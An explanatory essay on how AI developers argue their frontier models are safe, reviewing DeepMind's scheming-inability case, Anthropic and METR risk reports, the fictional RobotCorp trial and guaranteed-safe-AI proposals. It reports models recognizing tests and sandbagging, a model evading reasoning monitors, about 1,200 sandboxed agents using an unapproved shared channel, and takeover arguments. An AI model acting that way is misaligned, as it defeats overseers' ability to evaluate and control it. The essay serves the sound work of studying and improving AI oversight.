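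The top claims mostly concern catastrophes, not everyday mistakes. In a template for cyberattacks by Goemans and colleagues, the top claim is that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". DeepMind argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Although it is not called a safety case, the report serves much the same purpose.

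Developers can argue that a model won't cause a particular harm because it lacks the ability, because safeguards would stop it, or because it can be trusted not to use the ability it has. Researchers call these inability, control and trustworthiness arguments. Inability arguments are the easiest to make about a weak model, but they stop holding as models become more capable.

### Why the list of hazards is harder to complete

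A team has to define the system before listing its hazards. Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months on an external review of DeepMind's case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they report that they could not tell whether "the model" included the tools, memory and supporting software that people attach to it. DeepMind limited its claim to "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google, with its about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. A list of hazards that was complete for the research teams would miss many of the hazards of deployment across the whole company.

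A bridge designer decides how much weight the bridge will carry, but an AI developer has to test a model after training to find out what it can do, and the tests miss things. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and that users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. The developer is also trying to make the next model more capable. DeepMind's safety case relies on its model lacking certain abilities, including an understanding of its own situation. Barrett and Bloomfield's team points out that this understanding makes a model a more useful product, so DeepMind has a commercial reason to create it.

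Developers cannot test a model for a kind of cyberattack that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues propose monitoring for such attacks after release. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues point out that if there is some doubt about the monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires developers to estimate the risk before they accept it. They would then need to know how likely and how harmful an unknown attack is. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover whatever the cause. That is sensible for an attack that shuts down a service, but less so for one that steals secrets, because the theft cannot be undone.

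### Models that recognize tests

Unlike an aircraft wing in a wind tunnel, an AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. It might avoid misconduct it would otherwise commit, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging.

Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model might recognize the test. Suppose a safe model passes a set of tests 95 percent of the time, and a dangerous model that doesn't recognize them passes 10 percent of the time. On the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure, a pass then has a weight of 0.81. Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a dangerous model would recognize the tests and pass them all. Its overall chance of passing rises to 55 percent, and the weight of a pass falls to 0.27. Harder tests would barely help, because even if they caught every dangerous model that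 didn't recognize them, the weight would rise only to 0.31. The possibility that a model recognizes the tests is an undercutting defeater, and a noetic one, because running more tests of the same kind can't remove it.

Developers have evidence that models recognize tests. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model, describes more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily change its behavior. Reading its reasoning is one of the obvious ways to find out whether it did, but better evasion makes that check less reliable.

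Developers also rely on premises about the test environment. One is that agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) can't communicate if each works in a separate sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer system. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an investigation into an incident involving OpenAI's agents. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used a shared channel that nobody had approved. A side claim in a safety case that these agents were isolated would have been false. The hazard was easy to foresee, since preventing contact is one purpose of a sandbox, but the developers lacked good evidence that the sandboxes worked.

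### What outsiders found in DeepMind's case

DeepMind's argument has a simple outline:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and it would also need at least a basic awareness of its situation.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
- Therefore, it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the first by comparing the model to an employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

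The reviewers responded by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In each case, one bad change got through ordinary checks even though nobody had hidden anything, and a scheming model might need to get only one such change through to cause harm.

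The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. They had to supply their own definition because DeepMind gave none in its case. One clear exception is enough to refute the premise that people under ordinary oversight *cannot* cause severe harm, even if, as a defender of DeepMind could argue, causing a disaster by accident is easier than causing one on purpose without being noticed beforehand.

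For the second premise, DeepMind had tested the model on tasks that require stealth or situational awareness. The reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use. DeepMind also had no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging. Two reviewers tried weighing the evidence formally. They found this valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they didn't find the results useful.

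This is a harsh verdict on a document that may have been written purely as research. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a release, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it to decide on one. They also praised DeepMind for publishing an argument explicit enough to attack, including several defeaters that the company had identified itself.

### Putting the doubts in order

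A team with a long list of defeaters has to start somewhere. Barrett's earlier team applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyberattack template and kept its rule that developers must dismiss every defeater or accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds an order of work:

1. Start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, such as a doubt about a reasoning step.
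2. Then take those that would force the largest changes to the system or the argument if they were true, because such changes can make other work useless.
3. Rank the rest by a score. Add the chance that the defeater is true to the confidence the top claim would gain if the team refuted it, and divide the sum by the effort of investigating.

The team tried this on one part of the template, the claim that a company could detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take the model offline within seven days. The seven days allow one to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch off the model. One defeater is that earlier novel attacks went unnoticed for weeks. It scores 1.38, using made-up figures of 0.75 for its probability, 0.08 for the gain in confidence and 0.6 for effort. The other is that managers might be under pressure to keep the model running. It scores 0.85,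 so the team would investigate it second.

The first two rules are good advice. The score is less convincing, because it counts the full gain from refuting a defeater even when the defeater is probably true and so unlikely to be refuted.

Judging confidence was even harder. The seven-day claim depends on seven items that somebody has to estimate. To be 95 percent confident in the claim, the team would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each item, whether it multiplied the confidences or added up the doubts. With illustrative figures between 60 and 90 percent, multiplying gave about 17 percent confidence in the claim, and adding up the doubts gave a lower bound of zero. The claim is only a small part of one safety case about one kind of harm.

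The team had no human experts available, so it asked 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to play forecasters, economists and other specialists. The copies estimated that seven of the template's eight defeaters were each between 62 and 73 percent likely to be true. Repeated runs gave similar figures. The team counts this as an advantage, but it is a limited one because copies of one model will tend to have the same blind spots, even in different roles. The team did not trust the final numbers as absolute values, and thought a detailed understanding shared by developers and regulators might be the most realistic goal.

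### From completeness to understanding

*Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) develops that goal. A safety case used to be good evidence that somebody understood the system, because nobody could write one without that understanding. Now an AI tool can produce a fluent, consistent case that no human has thought through. People also overestimate how well they understand complicated things until somebody asks them to explain each step.

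Bloomfield borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of understanding, in which a person understands something when they can use what they know to explain, predict and act, rather than just repeat it. Elgin also thinks understanding often depends on descriptions that are false but "true enough" for the purpose, such as a subway map with the distances wrong. Every safety case relies on simplifications like this, so the team has to ask whether each one is accurate enough for the decision. That question is more manageable than whether the case includes everything.

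Bloomfield proposes two documents. An Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision. In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker states what they do and don't understand. Reviewers can test this statement, for instance by planting a plausible error in the material to see whether the decision-maker notices, or by asking them to defend the case without help from an AI.

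In computer security, Dykstra's *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) takes a similar position. Dykstra regards partial understanding as permanent and wants organizations to record what remains unknown and who is responsible for it. Dykstra notes that colleagues often say when something is beyond their knowledge, while AI systems tend to sound equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds for what they say.

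None of this finds a missing hazard by itself. The pharmacists at the London clinic understood their work well and still produced incomplete lists. At Fukushima and at Boeing, somebody had imagined the danger, so those accidents don't fit Bloomfield's view that disasters come from failures of imagination. They may still support the proposal better than Bloomfield's own argument does. If TEPCO's managers had been required to explain in their own words why a 15.7-meter wave didn't matter, they would have found it hard to leave the question with an engineering society for almost three years.

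### A trial at an imaginary robot company

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried the method on RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. Over twelve weeks, a team of four played the safety experts and the decision-makers.

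The team hoped to reuse DeepMind's safety case, as an aircraft maker might rely on a supplier's case for an engine. It couldn't, because DeepMind's argument assumed DeepMind's own oversight, which a customer doesn't receive with the model. The threshold for harm was also too high for RobotCorp, which wanted to keep losses below $10 million. DeepMind's case was about billion-dollar disasters, so it didn't cover accidents such as a robot crushing someone's hand.

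So the team turned to a control argument, with monitoring of the agent's code and safeguards on the robots themselves. It then listed 18 defeaters. By the end it had disposed of only the first, by replacing the assumption that it attacked. The other 17 remained unresolved in some form, including these:

| What the defeater challenges | The doubt | The team's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Human-style oversight | The agent may act faster than people can respond | High severity |
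| The claim that four safety properties are jointly sufficient | They may all fail for the same reason | High severity |
| Tests of stealth and awareness | The model may recognize the tests and adjust its behavior | High for the inability argument; doesn't apply to the controls |
| The top claim's target of 1 in 10,000 | Nobody derived the figure | Moderate severity |
| The side claim that all residual risks have been identified | Using the agent may change employees' behavior in unforeseeable ways | High severity; more evidence can't settle it |

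The third assessment is partly right. A mechanical limit on a robot's force works the same way whether or not the model can detect that it is being tested. But the team would also have to test the software that checks the agent's code for sabotage. If the agent detects those tests, it may not produce its best-hidden sabotage, so the team still couldn't be sure the software would catch it.

The doubt in the last row is the old problem of completeness, and Assurance 2.0 has no satisfactory answer to it. The team can't refute the doubt. To accept it as a residual risk, the team would have to estimate how much harm unforeseeable changes in behavior could do. But the team can reduce the exposure. The case covers only three months, and a new version of the model would need fresh validation before it could contribute code again.

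Faced with this list, the team changed the chief executive's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for better controls and more evidence. Open defeaters don't block the new decision, because they are the reason for spending the money. Barrett and colleagues consider the main result of the trial to be that trying to justify their understanding led them to change both the system and the question. Comparing the case with official British guidance on disloyal employees also revealed dangers they had left out, such as an AI agent helping a malicious person get access to company systems.

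For each gap in their knowledge, the people playing decision-makers recorded how well they understood the subject and whether the decision depended on it. The decision depended on where the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from, which they didn't know, but not on the internal structure of Gemini 2.5, since only the model's results mattered. This distinction is useful, and a busy executive could apply it. The team designed tests of understanding but never gave them to anyone, and it had no real evidence about the controls. The trial therefore shows that people can fill in the documents and learn from doing so, but not that the documents lead to safer decisions.

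### The stress test

The same researchers then chose an argument with far higher stakes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contend that building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Barrett and colleagues reconstruct this as four claims, all of which have to be true:

- Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
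- The resulting system would not have goals compatible with human survival.
- It would overpower any human attempt to control it.
- The first fatal failure would be final.

This is the reverse of a safety case, since its top claim is that the system is catastrophically unsafe. The researchers could fit it into their framework, but much of the content changed because nobody can describe the design or surroundings of a system that doesn't exist. They had to use a general category of system and more theoretical and indirect evidence. They also found that Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed remedy, an international treaty, needs two more claims that the book defends much less fully: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must agree on it now.

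The reconstruction helps show where people disagree, but it could mislead someone who wants reassurance. Suppose a reader thinks the four claims are independent and each has a 50 percent chance of being true. The reader will probably reject the book's conclusion, yet there is still about a 6 percent chance that all four claims are true. No engineer would accept a 6 percent chance of a reactor meltdown, let alone of human extinction. To show that superintelligence was safe, a developer would need very strong evidence against at least one of the claims, which is more than a reader needs to find the book unconvincing.

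### The York critique

Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York object to how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. In most industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Many AI researchers instead treat it as a justification for release. Their argument is then, in effect, that the developers tested the finished model and found nothing bad enough to prevent its release.

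Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". An AI developer could likewise identify hazards before training and change its training methods to limit what the model learns about chemical and biological weapons. It could also reconsider a new design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case make the related complaint that it covers the product but not the processes and organization that produced it.

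This criticism seems fair, and acting on it would produce better cases, but it might not make them much more complete. Engine designers know which choices prevent a turbine blade from cracking. AI developers know much less about which training choices prevent a model from deceiving people, so a full record of those choices would be weaker evidence than a similar record for an engine.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

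METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, sometimes with access to material that the public can't see. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after receiving an unredacted text. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* considers Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported that claim.

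That is a criticism of Anthropic's argument, and the risk may still have been very low. A developer's conclusion can be correct even if its argument doesn't show that it is, as with the team that tested the wrong version of its program.

Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. If the risk was low only because those models couldn't do much research alone, that reason won't apply to a model that can, whereas good safeguards might still work. Someone who reads only that the risk is very low can't tell which reason to rely on.

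### Guaranteed safe AI

If tests are such poor evidence, one could try to do without them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that developers of dangerous AI systems supply a mathematical guarantee. It has three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

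Bridges are one of their precedents. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. In principle, a proof would also deal with the problem of systems recognizing tests, because it covers every input, whether or not the system takes that input for a test.

The difficulty is in the world model, which Dalrymple and colleagues require to represent all future effects relevant to safety and to err on the side of caution where feasible. This requirement is a mathematical form of the side claim that every hazard is on the list. As Bloomfield observes, proving software correct would greatly increase confidence in it, but people would still have to ask whether the models behind the proof apply to the real world. The proving tools need checking too, as the faults in Lean's runtime and kernel show.

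Suppose engineers prove that one of RobotCorp's robots can never hit a worker, using a world model that assumes people move no faster than 2 meters per second. The proof doesn't cover someone who falls off a ladder. The engineers could allow for 10 meters per second, which covers most falls in a workshop, but the robot might then have to stop whenever anybody came near. That is acceptable for one robot, but nobody knows what would correspond to a maximum speed for a model that advises millions of people. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even "harm" is hard to define formally.

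As with any very small calculated risk, the chance that the world model omits something important can matter far more than the proved figure. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several world models at once, which helps if the models don't all omit the same thing.

The proposal is most promising for systems with a narrow job in surroundings that people control, where engineers can make the world resemble the world model, for example by fencing off a robot. For a general-purpose assistant, it replaces doubt about the tests with doubt about the world model, which is at least written down for critics to examine.

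### Whether to write these cases at all

The reviewers of DeepMind's case believe that no results from tests of a model's behavior can justify such a high-stakes decision on their own. Together with the 99.3 percent calculation and METR's criticism of Anthropic's argument, their view is a strong argument that nobody can yet write a high-assurance case for one of the most capable models. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research goes further, and thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His objection is close to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, and it has more force when a company is in a hurry to release a product.

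Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks throughout development. A better reply may be that attempts to write safety cases have exposed problems. DeepMind stated the premise that ordinary oversight stops nearly everyone, and six part-time reviewers found a serious counterexample. If DeepMind had published only its test scores, the premise would have been just as weak, but the weakness would have been much harder to notice. In a fictional example, RobotCorp's safety team found that it was not ready to deploy anything.

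These benefits depend on the case being able to fail. A developer could say in advance which findings would delay a release, and give outside reviewers enough time and access to look for them. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had little contact with the company and took three months, which is a long time in an industry that releases models so often. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information, instead of reconstructing it themselves.

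Barrett and colleagues also ask AI companies to tell customers what their safety claims depend on. Suppliers of railway signaling components state the conditions under which their safety claims hold and what the buyer must do to maintain them. An AI company could do the same, even if its claims were modest. RobotCorp would then know which safeguards it had to build and could start its own list of hazards from the ways the developer already knew the model could fail.
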